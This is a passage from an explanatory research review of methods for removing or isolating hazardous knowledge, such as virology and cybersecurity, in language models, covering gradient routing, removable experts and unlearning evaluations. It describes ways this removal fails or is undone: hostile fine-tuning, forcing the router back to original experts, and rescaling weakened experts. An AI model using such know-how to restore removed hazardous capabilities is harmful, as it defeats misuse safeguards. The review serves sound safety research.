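The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a company's private code. The general papers went through the same processing as the specialised ones, so that the experiment would measure knowledge of the subject rather than familiarity with the layout of papers. Each module had 49 million weights.

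Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with three alternatives. For filtering, they trained five separate models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one subject each. For LoRA, they trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a small set of extra weights for each subject. The third alternative, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes an already trained model as uncertain as possible about hazardous text. The table gives the compute ratios they report, averaged over five configurations, one with no specialised subjects and four with one each.

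| Method | General text | Subjects kept | Subjects removed | Removed, after hostile fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

MaxEnt looks best until fine-tuning, which brings it almost back to the baseline. The same thing happened to the refusal-trained model in Łucki and colleagues' experiment.

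This test gives a model with deleted units and a filtered model the same retraining, a comparison that was missing for heads, neurons and weights located in finished models. The leftover knowledge, measured as the difference from the filtered model after fine-tuning, is 0.05 for GRAM and 0.33 for MaxEnt. GRAM's figure is small but probably not zero, since its uncertainty range doesn't overlap with that of filtering. Some leftover knowledge is to be expected, because the general weights learned from half of the hazardous text. Deleting a LoRA adapter leaves no such knowledge, because the model underneath never trained on the specialised text.

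The averages hide large differences between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's compute ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. Lisp, the one harmless subject, lowers the average considerably. If each subject scores about the same in every configuration, Roland and colleagues' averages imply a ratio of about 0.7 for virology when its module is off. Filtering gives similar averages, so most of the remaining knowledge probably comes from general text rather than from a flaw in GRAM. Still, a developer who deleted the cybersecurity module would release a model that predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three-quarters of the way through its training.

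GRAM and LoRA differ more when a user needs several subjects at once. With all four modules on, GRAM's ratio fell from 0.99 to 0.95 for virology and from 0.96 to 0.90 for general text. With all four LoRA adapters on, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.78 for virology and from 0.95 to 0.76 for general text. Four modules that work together give 16 possible versions of the model from one training run. Roland and colleagues can't clearly explain why GRAM's modules combine better, especially since the team never trained more than one module at a time.

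### From 50 million to 5 billion weights

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, using more training text for larger models. These runs kept virology and removed the other three subjects, so they don't show how well GRAM removes virology from a larger model.

| Weights | Removed, filtering | Removed, GRAM | After fine-tuning, filtering | After fine-tuning, GRAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
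| 50 million | 0.67 | 0.70 | 1.05 | 1.09 |
| 200 million | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 800 million | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 2 billion | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 5 billion | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

GRAM stays close to filtering throughout, and both remove more as the models grow. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model reading specialised text mostly learns general features of language that it could have learned elsewhere, while a larger one learns more about the subject itself.

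The last two columns need more caution. The hostile fine-tuning always used about half a million tokens per subject. The training set sizes imply that this was over a fifth of the text on each subject in the smallest run but only about 0.2% in the largest. Some of the apparent gain in durability therefore comes from an attack that became a hundred times smaller relative to the training. An attacker trying to restore a subject to a larger model would presumably collect more text.

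Roland and colleagues also caution that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The compute ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines are better too. A ratio of 0.42 at five billion weights means the model does as well as a five-billion-weight baseline that has been through 42% of its training, which is far better than a fully trained model with 50 million weights does. The risk of misuse depends on absolute ability, so a large model with its virology module deleted might still know enough virology to be dangerous, while a small model with every module active might not.

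The models with two and five billion weights were each trained only once. The largest GRAM model's ratio of 1.51 on virology, the subject it kept, is an artefact, because Roland and colleagues changed how they combined gradients at that size but forgot to reduce the extra exposure to specialised text that had compensated for the old procedure. They expect GRAM to match filtering there with better settings.

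### With half the labels missing

All of these experiments had accurate labels. To test the methods with missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half the text and trained models with 400 million weights. Filtering and LoRA treated unlabelled text as general. GRAM ran and updated every module on it, relying on absorption to separate the knowledge.

| Method | General text | Removed | Removed, after hostile fine-tuning |
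|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

GRAM removes more hazardous knowledge than filtering does here, but fine-tuning shrinks the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of the knowledge from unlabelled text seems to have reached the general weights, where it was hard to use without the modules but easy to recover with fine-tuning.

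The test may also overstate how well GRAM handles real labelling mistakes. Roland and colleagues removed labels at random, whereas a real classifier misses the documents that are hardest to recognise, and those may be too unlike the labelled ones for the module to absorb. Few developers would miss half of the hazardous text. Shilov and colleagues note that the classifier in O'Brien and colleagues' filter caught 98% of it, although more than half of what it flagged was harmless. GRAM's practical advantage might therefore be that developers can label less aggressively and throw away less of the useful text.

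### Separate neurons for every source

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, June 2026) applies the idea at a much finer scale. Its models, called NULLs, can separate millions of sources, such as individual articles. They were designed mainly for copyright and privacy, where the owner of one document may ask a developer to remove it.

Each MLP layer has 500 shared neurons, which run on every article, and a pool of 8,000 others. The article's title seeds a random-number generator that picks 100 neurons from the pool, so the same article always gets the same 100. Articles draw from a common pool because a separate module for each of the six million Wikipedia articles would make the model far too large. Training uses no gradient mask, so each article updates every neuron that runs on it.

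Ghosal and colleagues argue that separation happens anyway because of interference. Every article updates the shared neurons, but only one article in 80 updates a given neuron in the pool. A fact that appears in a single article is therefore easier to learn in that article's own neurons. Once those neurons have learned it, little error remains to update the shared neurons, much as in absorption. Facts repeated across many articles build up in the shared neurons.

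Ghosal and colleagues trained a model with about one billion weights on Wikipedia and tested it on facts with one word or phrase missing. They counted a fact as known if the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the average of several plausible wrong ones. To "unlearn" an article, they ran the model with the neurons of the article most similar to it. The model then lost most of the facts found only in the unlearned article and kept those that other articles shared. It closely matched a model retrained without the article, even on facts that the retrained model could work out from related articles. Two unlearning methods applied only after training damaged shared facts about as fast as facts found only in the article.

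In another experiment, the sources were 5,000 clusters of web pages and one more cluster containing the seven Harry Potter books. With the books' neurons off, the model predicted the books no better than a model retrained without them. An automated search for prompts to make it recite passages also did no better than on the retrained model. When Ghosal and colleagues fine-tuned on some of the text and tested on the rest, the NULLs model relearned the books at the same pace as the retrained model, while fine-tuning undid NPO, a post-hoc method, within ten steps. On four general benchmarks, NULLs averaged 56.0% and an ordinary model of the same size averaged 55.5%.

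The Wikipedia design would be a poor fit for hazardous knowledge because it preserves whatever several sources have in common, and most of virology appears in many papers. To remove virology knowledge, a developer would have to treat all the virology papers as a single source from the start, as Ghosal and colleagues did with the Harry Potter books.

In these experiments, switching neurons off also left the knowledge in the weights, so anyone who had the weights and the article's title could work out which neurons to turn back on. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a developer can zero the neurons permanently, but sources share them. By calculation, any two articles share on average 1.25 of their 100 neurons, so zeroing one article's neurons would do little harm to another. Zeroing those of 100 articles would remove about 72% of the neuron pool.

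### What these experiments leave open

For hazardous subjects, these studies measured only the models' prediction error on text. None of them asked a model to plan an attack or help with a laboratory procedure. Shilov and colleagues say their models were too small to give meaningful results even on WMDP. Prediction error generally tracks performance on real tasks, but a hazardous task might depend on a few facts, and an average over millions of tokens could hide whether the model knows them.

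The models are also small and have only been through pretraining. Commercial models are then trained to follow instructions, and Roland and colleagues don't know whether this would strengthen or weaken the separation. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) masks gradients later in training. It attaches two removable adapters to a model before reinforcement learning and, when it detects unintended behaviour, lets only one of them learn from it. It uses models with up to eight billion weights, but targets unintended behaviour rather than hazardous knowledge.

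Some subjects may be impossible to separate from general knowledge. In Roland and colleagues' experiments with children's stories, a filtered model that had never trained on stories about one topic, "Eras", still had a compute ratio of 0.90 on them. GRAM with the module deleted had the same ratio, so there was almost nothing specific to the topic to remove. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering will help much if the dangerous part of virology follows from ordinary biology in the same way. A later section describes experiments that use SGTM to vary this entanglement.

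Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable, as filtering is, to information in the prompt. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a commenter asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could work out the missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that a company can monitor what users put in the prompt, and that a model needs much more computation to read through virology material than to use knowledge it already has. That answer is reasonable for a model that a company runs itself, but nobody monitors the prompts of a model whose weights have been published.

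Alex Cloud co-wrote the gradient routing, SGTM and GRAM papers, so much of this evidence comes from overlapping teams. The NULLs results come from a separate group using a different method. They make it more believable that a model can keep knowledge in removable neurons and, once those neurons are removed, relearn it as slowly as if it had never had it.

### Use in deployed models

Anthropic, which worked on GRAM with the research company AE Studio, says it has not applied the method to its production models and is not sure it ever will. A search found no later report of GRAM in a deployed model. Besides the technical doubts, a developer would have to commit to the list of removable subjects before an expensive training run. Roland and colleagues also expect that the added complexity may put companies off.

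The method could matter most for models with published weights, since a developer could delete the modules before release and keep the complete version for vetted laboratories. In a statement last updated on 28 July 2026, Anthropic opposed banning open-weights models and called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It called the modular training research with AE Studio a promising way to make open-weights models safer. If such testing were required, a developer would have to show that the model is safe in absolute terms without its modules, which the compute ratio does not measure.

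## Hazardous knowledge moved into removable experts after pretraining

GRAM and SGTM only help developers who are about to train a new model. Many developers already have a finished one, in which knowledge of virology could spread throughout pretraining. If that model is a mixture of experts, an expert seems ideal to delete because the model still runs without it. Perhaps a developer could find the experts that handle virology and delete them.

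### Whether experts specialise by subject

That plan works only if the experts specialize by subject, and in ordinary models they mostly don't. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained an ordinary model with 128 experts in each layer, eight of which process each token. When they grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, they got groups such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. The words of a single document fell into many different groups.

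They then tried to keep only the experts that a subject needs. For each subject in MMLU, they ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them on sample questions and discarded the lowest-ranked ones. Keeping only the top quarter lowered the ordinary model's score by about 10 points, and keeping only the top eighth lowered it by about 15. The full model scored only about 42% on MMLU, so a 15-point drop leaves it close to guessing.

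EMO is a second model of the same size, trained with one extra rule. For each document, the router averages its scores over all the tokens to pick a pool of experts, then selects each token's experts from that pool. A page about medicine therefore uses much the same experts throughout. The groups of tokens that emerge correspond to topics such as health or US politics, even though nobody labels the documents by subject. Keeping only a quarter of EMO's experts lowered performance by about one point, and keeping an eighth lowered it by about three.

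Keeping only a subject's experts tests whether they are enough for that subject. A developer who wants to delete virology needs to know whether the model can still do virology without the virology experts, and whether its other abilities remain intact. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest that a developer could switch off biomedical experts where misuse is a concern, but they didn't try it.

The EMO study also tested adding the rule late, for the last 50 billion tokens of an ordinary model's training. With 32 experts kept, that model scored 38.8% on MMLU, compared with 41.4% for EMO. With eight kept, the scores were 32.1% and 36.1%. A developer can evidently add some separation to a model that has already learned its subjects, but training with the rule from the start works better.

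The experts that a subject uses most can also be the wrong ones to delete. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured routing share, the fraction of the router's weight that goes to a set of experts. In three models, between two and five experts per layer took as much as 70.5% of the weight, whatever the subject. In the examples examined, these experts handled question words and grammatical words, while biomedical terms went to many different experts depending on the context. In one model, suppressing the favoured experts in any one of the layers the paper highlights cut the MMLU score from 39% to between 3% and 12%. The paper has no comparison with random experts, but the favoured experts look a lot like the universal heads that Bair and colleagues found. A developer who deleted the experts with the largest routing share on virology papers might break the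 whole model.

Researchers still disagree about how specialised experts are. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) describes some that handle a single domain, including one for patent and legal citations. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) argues that there is no reason to expect routing to follow human categories unless the training objective encourages it. Both could be right, since legal citations are a much narrower category than virology. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the experts that a domain's text is preferentially routed to from those that most influence the model's output. It identifies each kind with a separate measurement, so a developer can't assume that the measurement for one kind will find the other.

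### Neurons that cross expert boundaries

Each expert contains hundreds or thousands of neurons, and specialisation may be clearer at that level. In November 2026, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, ranked the neurons in six models by how much each one contributes to a domain. For neuron i in expert e, the score on a collection of text is

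I = ‖w‖ × √( Σ over tokens t of [p(t) a(t)]² ),

where a(t) is the neuron's activation on token t, p(t) is the weight the router gives its expert (zero if the expert doesn't run), and ‖w‖ is the size of the weights through which the neuron writes its output. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it is active, its expert runs, and its output is large.

Zhou and colleagues selected the top 6.25% of neurons for each of five domains (chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code), then repeated the selection on fresh documents. Two selections for the same domain overlapped by 58–74%, compared with 15–24% for different domains. So the neurons specialise to some extent, but a domain's neurons aren't confined to a few experts. When they selected the top 12.5%, the 10% of experts with the most neurons for a domain held 36–62% of that domain's neurons. Deleting those experts would leave a large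 part of the domain's neurons in place and would also delete neurons that other domains use.

The selected neurons also depended on the format of the text. Within the same category, neurons selected on multiple-choice questions overlapped with those selected on ordinary text by only 35% on average. A developer who used WMDP questions to find a model's virology neurons might miss many of the neurons it uses to write about virology.

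Zhou and colleagues then zeroed the top 10% of neurons for one domain at a time. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the code neurons took HumanEval from 98.2% to zero, and removing the mathematics neurons took GSM8K from 97.1% to about 1%. Across all six models and nine tests, removing a random 10% never lowered a score by more than 16 points. The choice of neurons clearly mattered, but they tested each deletion only on tasks from its own domain, so the drops could partly reflect general damage. They also removed a hundred times the fraction of neurons that Han and colleagues ablated.

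Medicine is the domain closest to virology, but its results are hard to interpret. On PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe, Qwen3.5's score fell from 65.4% to about 52%. Answering "yes" every time scores 55.2%, only about 10 points below the original score, so we can't use the test to measure how much medical knowledge remained.

### Making new experts to delete

Jin and colleagues at Shanghai AI Laboratory developed REX (relocating into removable experts), which adds new experts to a finished model instead of looking for an existing one to delete. REX trains the model to use the new experts for hazardous text, then removes them. They published it in October 2026 with results in biology and cybersecurity for three models, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, Intern-S2 and Gemma-4-26B-A4B.

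The new experts start as copies. For every existing expert i, the experimenters count how often the router chooses it on hazardous text and on general text, and take the difference:

Δᵢ = frequency on hazardous text − frequency on general text.

In each layer they copy the eight experts with the largest difference, along with their router rows. The subtraction serves the same purpose as in Kum and colleagues' coding region. Without it, the experimenters would mostly copy experts that are highly active on every kind of text. They also multiply the originals of the copied experts by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, but setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.

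The model then trains on both kinds of text under a gradient mask. Among the experts, hazardous text can update only the new ones and general text only the old ones, but both kinds of text can update the router. On general text, the experimenters also block the new experts from running, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them. Attention heads and any MLP that runs on every token stay frozen.

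Two further terms in the loss steer the router. If z is the routing share of the new experts, averaged over tokens and layers, the first term is

λ_h × max(0, τ_h − z) on hazardous text,

λ_s × max(0, z − τ_s) on general text.

The first term penalises the router when the new experts get less than a share τ_h of hazardous text or more than a share τ_s of general text. The floor τ_h was 65% for Gemma 4 and 75% for the other two models in both subjects, and the ceiling τ_s was always 2%. An expert can still make the top eight on a general token, and so run, even if it gets little weight there. The second term therefore pushes the new experts' scores on general text below the top-eight cut-off by a margin.

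In four of the six experiments, including biology in Qwen3.5, the appendix lists a learning rate of zero for the new experts, so they stayed as they were copied, apart from a little random noise. Training changed only the router and the old experts. In these experiments, "relocating" therefore moved nothing into the new experts, which already had whatever the originals had.

### What each step removes

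After removing the new experts, Jin and colleagues apply a light version of RMU, which scrambles activations on hazardous text, to the remaining experts in three early layers. They also apply it to the original model, which has no new experts, making it possible to separate the effects of removing the experts and applying RMU. The table gives WMDP biology scores.

| Treatment | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
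|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Relocation and excision | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| RMU cleanup only | 41.6% | 33.3% | 48.5% |
| Relocation, excision and cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |

For Qwen3.5, excision lowers the score by about 20 points and the cleanup lowers it by another 30. The cleanup alone lowers it by nearly 42. On these scores alone, the new experts are a resource-intensive way to improve on RMU by 4 to 15 points, so the case for them depends on what happens after further training.

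A control experiment on Intern-S2 shows that the number of experts removed doesn't explain the effect of excision. After relocation, the model scored 79.4% in biology. When eight random old experts were removed from every layer and the new ones were kept, it averaged 78.9% over five repetitions. When the new experts were removed, it scored 64.3%, with about the same MMLU score.

But removing random experts is a weak control, because eight out of 256 would rarely run on a biology paper, whereas the training had sent most of the text to the new experts. A stricter control would remove the eight experts per layer that the original model uses most for hazardous text. If that also left about 64%, the training would have added nothing to the effect of deletion.

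The experimenters tested parts of the training on Intern-S2. With only the gradient mask, the rule behind SGTM, excision left 68.4%, about four points more than with the full method. It left 70.2% without the two router terms and 65.9% without the block on general text. Each figure comes from one run, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

The method also reduced other abilities, lowering Qwen3.5's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%. The abstract gives a change of less than three points because it compares the excised model with the full model after relocation and cleanup, which had already lowered the score a little. Most of the overall loss was in ten biology and health subjects, where the score fell from 86.9% to 66.9%, while the other subjects lost under three points.

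Jin and colleagues treat this as evidence that excision removes related knowledge that the cleanup only hides. On Intern-S2, the cleanup alone left the biology and health subjects at 85.8%, compared with 68.2% for the whole method. They may be right, but the loss would also affect students and doctors who use the public model.

### A large routing share and a small removal

Training shifted the routing of biology text to the new experts, roughly as intended. Their routing share on this text rose from 17–27% before training to 65–76% after it, so about eight experts per layer now receive most of the routing for hazardous biology. But deleting them removed only 35% of the above-chance score in Qwen3.5, 33% in Intern-S2 and 16% in Gemma 4.

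The new experts' routing share was lower in cybersecurity than in biology, at 35–47%, but excising them removed more of the above-chance score, 44% in Qwen3.5 and 41% in Intern-S2. A developer who used routing share to predict which subject would be easier to delete would have been wrong for both models.

One reason is that training directly rewarded the share, which makes it weak evidence of anything else. The loss set a floor of 65% or 75%, and the model ended up near it. Training also set a ceiling of 2% on general text, but the share in Intern-S2 reached 20.2%.

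The more basic reason is that the method starts by creating something like the first toy model, in which units U and V each hold a full copy of the knowledge. The new experts are copies of old ones, which stay in the model. Once the new experts are removed, the router picks its top eight from those left, including the shrunken originals. Training on general text is supposed to remove the biology knowledge from the originals, but the scores after excision suggest that it removes rather little. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge stays in the old experts, and that some is in the attention heads and other parts that relocation doesn't change.

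Multiplying an expert by 0.5 is easy to reverse. Someone with the weights could also try scaling the original experts back up without any training data, though nobody seems to have tested this.

Similar problems arise wherever researchers assume that routing questions away from an expert removes its knowledge. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *GRIP* that ordinary unlearning often teaches a mixture-of-experts model to send hazardous questions to different experts, leaving the knowledge in the original ones. Someone with the weights can then force the router to use the original experts. This attack recovered 11% of the hazardous knowledge after ordinary unlearning and 3% after their own method, which restricts changes to the router.

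In *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, Huang and Singh (2026) add private experts to a model and let only authorised users reach them. They state that they can guarantee no private expert runs for anyone else, but not that the public model lacks the same ability. In one of their tests, on 160 tool-use problems, the model solved 15.0% without the private experts and 14.4% with them.

Jin and colleagues' second argument that the new experts hold the knowledge is that putting them back into the cleaned, excised Qwen3.5 raises its biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. But before the cleanup, putting back the same experts raised the score only from 62.9% to 81.8%. Because the same experts produced a gain of 19 points before the cleanup and 48 after it, the gain can't be a measure of how much biology they contain.

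A more likely explanation is that the cleanup scrambles the old experts in three early layers, and the new experts give hazardous text a partly intact path through those layers. Later layers then receive activations they can use again. Part of the 48-point jump would come from knowledge that was in the later layers all along, much as restoring unit G in the second toy model would bring back facts stored elsewhere.

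### Fine-tuning before or after the excision

Jin and colleagues imitated ordinary later training by fine-tuning all the model's weights on instruction data, in two orders.

The experimenters recommend that the developer put the new experts back after the cleanup, fine-tune the full model, and cut the experts out just before release. Authorised users get the full model, and the public gets the version without the experts. In the other order, the experimenters fine-tuned the model after removing the experts. The table gives WMDP biology scores after fine-tuning. Its RMU row is for a separately tuned version of RMU applied to the original model.

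| Model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, fine-tuned | 84.0% | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| RMU, then fine-tuned | 78.3% | 82.0% | 60.8% |
| Excised and cleaned, then fine-tuned | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Fine-tuned with the new experts, then excised | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

The headline result, 42.8% for Qwen3.5, describes the public model on the day of its release. Only the developer can produce this result, because only the developer has the new experts to put back. Anyone who downloads the public model has to train it without them. The third row is closest to that situation, and its score rises from 32.4% to 63.0%.

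Excision still removes 69% of the original Qwen3.5's above-chance score in the developer's order and 35% in the downloader's, compared with 8% for RMU. So excision does protect against ordinary fine-tuning, but only about half as much as the headline result implies. Its advantage over RMU is smaller on Gemma 4, where the excised model ends only five points below the RMU baseline in biology and the two are level at 35.7% in cybersecurity.

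In the third row, the fine-tuned scores for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 (63.0% and 64.6%) are almost the same as their scores after excision without any cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). This suggests that fine-tuning undid the cleanup and left only the effect of the excision, which would fit everything else known about RMU. The match could still be a coincidence, since the experimenters didn't fine-tune a model that had been through excision only, and part of the cleanup seems to have survived on Gemma 4.

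The reason the order matters so much is less certain. Jin and colleagues explain that, while the new experts are present, the router sends them any text related to the hazardous subject. Most of what the model learns from that text goes into the new experts and is removed with them. This resembles the absorption that Cloud and colleagues described. The new experts also give such text a working path through the scrambled layers, so training is less likely to repair the old one. A downloader's model has no other path, so training can reduce its errors on related text only by repairing the scrambled layers.

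Either way, the benefit depends on having the new experts during training, and it may not last after the model is released. The finished public model scored 42.8%, and nobody fine-tuned it again. If it behaved like the model in the third row, further fine-tuning would raise its score towards 63%.

### The attacks nobody ran

Jin and colleagues removed the life-science subsets from the instruction data, so the model learned little or no new biology from the fine-tuning. Most of the 31-point rise to 63.0% must therefore have come from knowledge still in the weights, which makes the rise stronger evidence against the claim of removal. Leaving out biology also made the test easier for the method to pass than real use would be, because an ordinary customer's data would include some biology and a hostile customer's would include a lot.

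Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include fine-tuning on hazardous text, an attack that Roland and colleagues and O'Brien and colleagues both ran on their own models. An excised model that regains more than half of its lost points after fine-tuning on harmless instructions would presumably regain more from virology papers, but how quickly is unknown.

Even such a test would lack a filtered model for comparison, because every available version of Qwen3.5 has seen the subject. Each training run also used the same random seed, so the figures don't show how much the results would vary across repeats of the whole procedure.

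The experiments also didn't test the weaker attacker, who can only type prompts. All of the hazardous-knowledge scores come from WMDP's multiple-choice questions in their standard wording. The experimenters didn't rephrase the questions, search for prompts that bring the answers back, or ask for an explanation in prose. Asking for prose is the easiest of these tests and probably the one to run first, because Zhou and colleagues, whose study included the same Qwen3.5 model, found little overlap between the neurons for multiple-choice questions and those for ordinary text.

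## Experiments in which the location or separation of knowledge is set in advance

Harmless fine-tuning restored more than half of the biology score that Qwen3.5 had lost in Jin and colleagues' experiment. Nobody knows where a model like Qwen3.5 stores its knowledge of biology, so researchers could not locate the knowledge that had survived.

This makes it hard to check any method of locating knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues say that grading one attribution method against another is circular, since both could be wrong. For example, *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* finds its concept vectors by checking which words each set of weights makes more likely. An unlearning method that left those vectors alone would fail the paper's test even if most of the knowledge were elsewhere. Deleting the vectors removed knowledge of the concept, but that shows only that the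 vectors are necessary.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the weights first and then training new information into them.

### Planting one sentence at a time

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, planted single sentences in randomly chosen neurons. Each of the 156 sentences defined something that became well known in 2021, after the models' training data was collected, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they took a fresh copy of a model, chose 1% or 0.1% of its MLP neurons, and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model could recite the sentence almost perfectly.

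Five location methods then each picked the neurons that seemed most responsible for the sentence. The experimenters scored them by

recall = planted neurons among those picked / all planted neurons.

All five methods did far better than random picking. The best, Hard Concrete, freezes the model and scales each neuron's output by a trained value between 0 and 1, with a penalty for each value above 0. It picks the neurons whose values stay above 0 despite the penalty because the model needs them to recite the sentence. When the sentence was planted in 0.1% of neurons and the method picked 0.5%, it found more than 80% of the planted neurons in three of the four models. Because it picks five times as many neurons as were planted, only 16% of its picks are right when it finds 80% of them.

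In a companion test, Chang and colleagues used passages that the models had memorised in ordinary pretraining, so nobody knew which neurons stored them. For each passage, they deleted the 0.5% of neurons that each method selected. In Pythia-6.9B, deleting the neurons chosen by Hard Concrete lowered accuracy at reciting the passage by 57.7 points, compared with 0.2 points for random neurons. It also lowered accuracy on other memorised passages by 14.7 points. In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons selected for one postal address also impaired recall of other addresses. Without known locations to check against, Chang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the method was imprecise or the model used the same neurons for related passages.

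The five methods ranked in the same order in both tests, which is some reason to think that finding planted text resembles finding text a model learned naturally. The method that scores each neuron by the effect of deleting it alone did worse than the two that learn to mask many neurons together, which fits the earlier evidence that units can substitute for one another. But reciting a passage is a narrow kind of memory. Chang and colleagues also tested only whether the methods could locate text. They didn't unlearn or retrain anything, so their results leave open whether knowing the location helps.

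### Planting invented people

LACUNA (Boglioni and colleagues, July 2026) plants much more material and uses it to test unlearning. It takes 1,200 profiles of invented people from an existing collection. Fake articles, forum threads, reviews and social media posts mention these people's email addresses, phone numbers, birth cities and driver's licence numbers.

The experimenters divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a separate, random 5% of the weights. They then continued pretraining two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights, on 3.4 billion tokens about these people and 4.3 billion tokens of general text. A gradient mask let text about a person update only the weights assigned to that person's group, while general text could update all the weights. Three groups became the forget data and the other three the retain data, so the forget data had updated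 only a known 15% of the weights. The scheme excluded input embeddings, normalisation layers and the last two layers.

Unlike the removable neurons in SGTM or GRAM, these designated weights were already in use in a pretrained model before the knowledge was planted in them, and training on general text kept updating them. Deleting them would probably badly damage the model, so LACUNA tests whether it helps to *edit* the right weights.

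The planted knowledge is also not very concentrated. With masks of 1% or 2%, neither model memorised enough of the personal details to be useful, so the experimenters chose 5%. In the larger model, the forget groups' weights number in the hundreds of millions.

The planting seems to have done the models little harm. Their scores on general benchmarks stayed close to the originals', and a classifier trained to recognise the designated weights by their statistics did only slightly better than guessing. The experimenters kept only details that the models could recall when asked, which gave them 100 people to forget and 100 to retain for each kind of detail.

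### Which weights does unlearning change?

Boglioni and colleagues compared three existing methods with one that had inside information:

- SimNPO is a variant of NPO and can change any weight.
- AlphaEdit is a descendant of ROME. It edits MLP matrices in layers 4 to 8 and adjusts each edit to protect other facts.
- MemFlex compares the gradients from the forget and retain data, and trains only the parts of the model where they differ.
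- OracleGrad receives the true list of designated weights and may change only those. Within them, it raises the error on the forget data and lowers it on the retain data.

To measure localisation precision, the experimenters give every weight a score, such as how far unlearning moved it, and calculate an AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen designated weight has a higher score than a randomly chosen weight from outside:

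AUC = pairs in which the designated weight scores higher / all pairs of one designated and one outside weight,

with ties counting as half. Suppose, with invented numbers, that unlearning moves three designated weights by 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, and four outside weights by 0.6, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. There are 12 possible pairs. The designated weight moved further in 4 + 3 + 2 = 9 of them, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that ignored the location would get 0.5, and a perfect one would get 1.

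The table shows the results for email addresses, with the smaller model first in each cell. The middle columns give the share of tokens that the model still gets right in its answers.

| Method | Answers to forget | Answers to keep | Change in MMLU | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% / 37.1% | 58.8% / 69.2% | +0.1 / +0.2 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% / 1.6% | 98.0% / 100% | −1.5 / −1.5 | 0.500 / 0.500 |
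| SimNPO | 17.7% / 9.8% | 100% / 100% | −1.8 / −28.8 | 0.515 / 0.512 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% / 1.6% | 100% / 100% | −1.2 / −1.5 | 0.915 / 0.911 |

SimNPO's AUC of 0.515 means that the designated weight would score higher in about 515 of 1,000 random pairs, compared with about 500 by chance. Even this figure is generous, because Boglioni and colleagues scored the weights in several ways, including with a classifier that combined all the measures, and reported whichever gave the highest AUC. The other three kinds of personal detail gave nearly identical values.

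OracleGrad's score of 0.915 is not an achievement, as Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge, because the method can change only the designated weights. It may be more surprising that the score is below 1. If OracleGrad had moved 83% of the designated weights and left the rest unchanged, the ties between those unchanged weights and the other weights would be enough to produce 0.915, but the experiment doesn't establish that this is the reason.

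The other methods score low partly because of the experiment's design. The designated weights are scattered at random through every matrix, so methods that pick whole matrices or modules, as AlphaEdit and MemFlex do, will catch designated and undesignated weights in the same proportion. Boglioni and colleagues checked precision within the parts that each method could edit, and found it no better. But a real model presumably doesn't scatter its knowledge at random, and a method that is very bad at finding random weights might do better with whatever structure training produces. They also tried masks made of whole heads and neurons, which held the personal details about equally well, but they ran the main experiments on scattered weights.

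This may also be why Chang and colleagues' results look much more promising. Their planted units were whole neurons holding one sentence each, and their methods were used only to find them. Nobody has reported running Hard Concrete on LACUNA's models.

There are also reasons to be somewhat suspicious of the output scores in the table. The forget and retain questions always ask about different kinds of detail, because some methods did poorly when both asked about the same kind. A model could therefore score well by failing every question about email addresses, much as Guo and colleagues' models could have passed by never answering "basketball". MemFlex looks as good as OracleGrad on the larger model, but it left that model assigning a probability of about 0% to the answers it was meant to keep, compared with 99.9% for OracleGrad. The correct tokens were still the most likely ones, but only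 by a small margin.

### Making the details resurface

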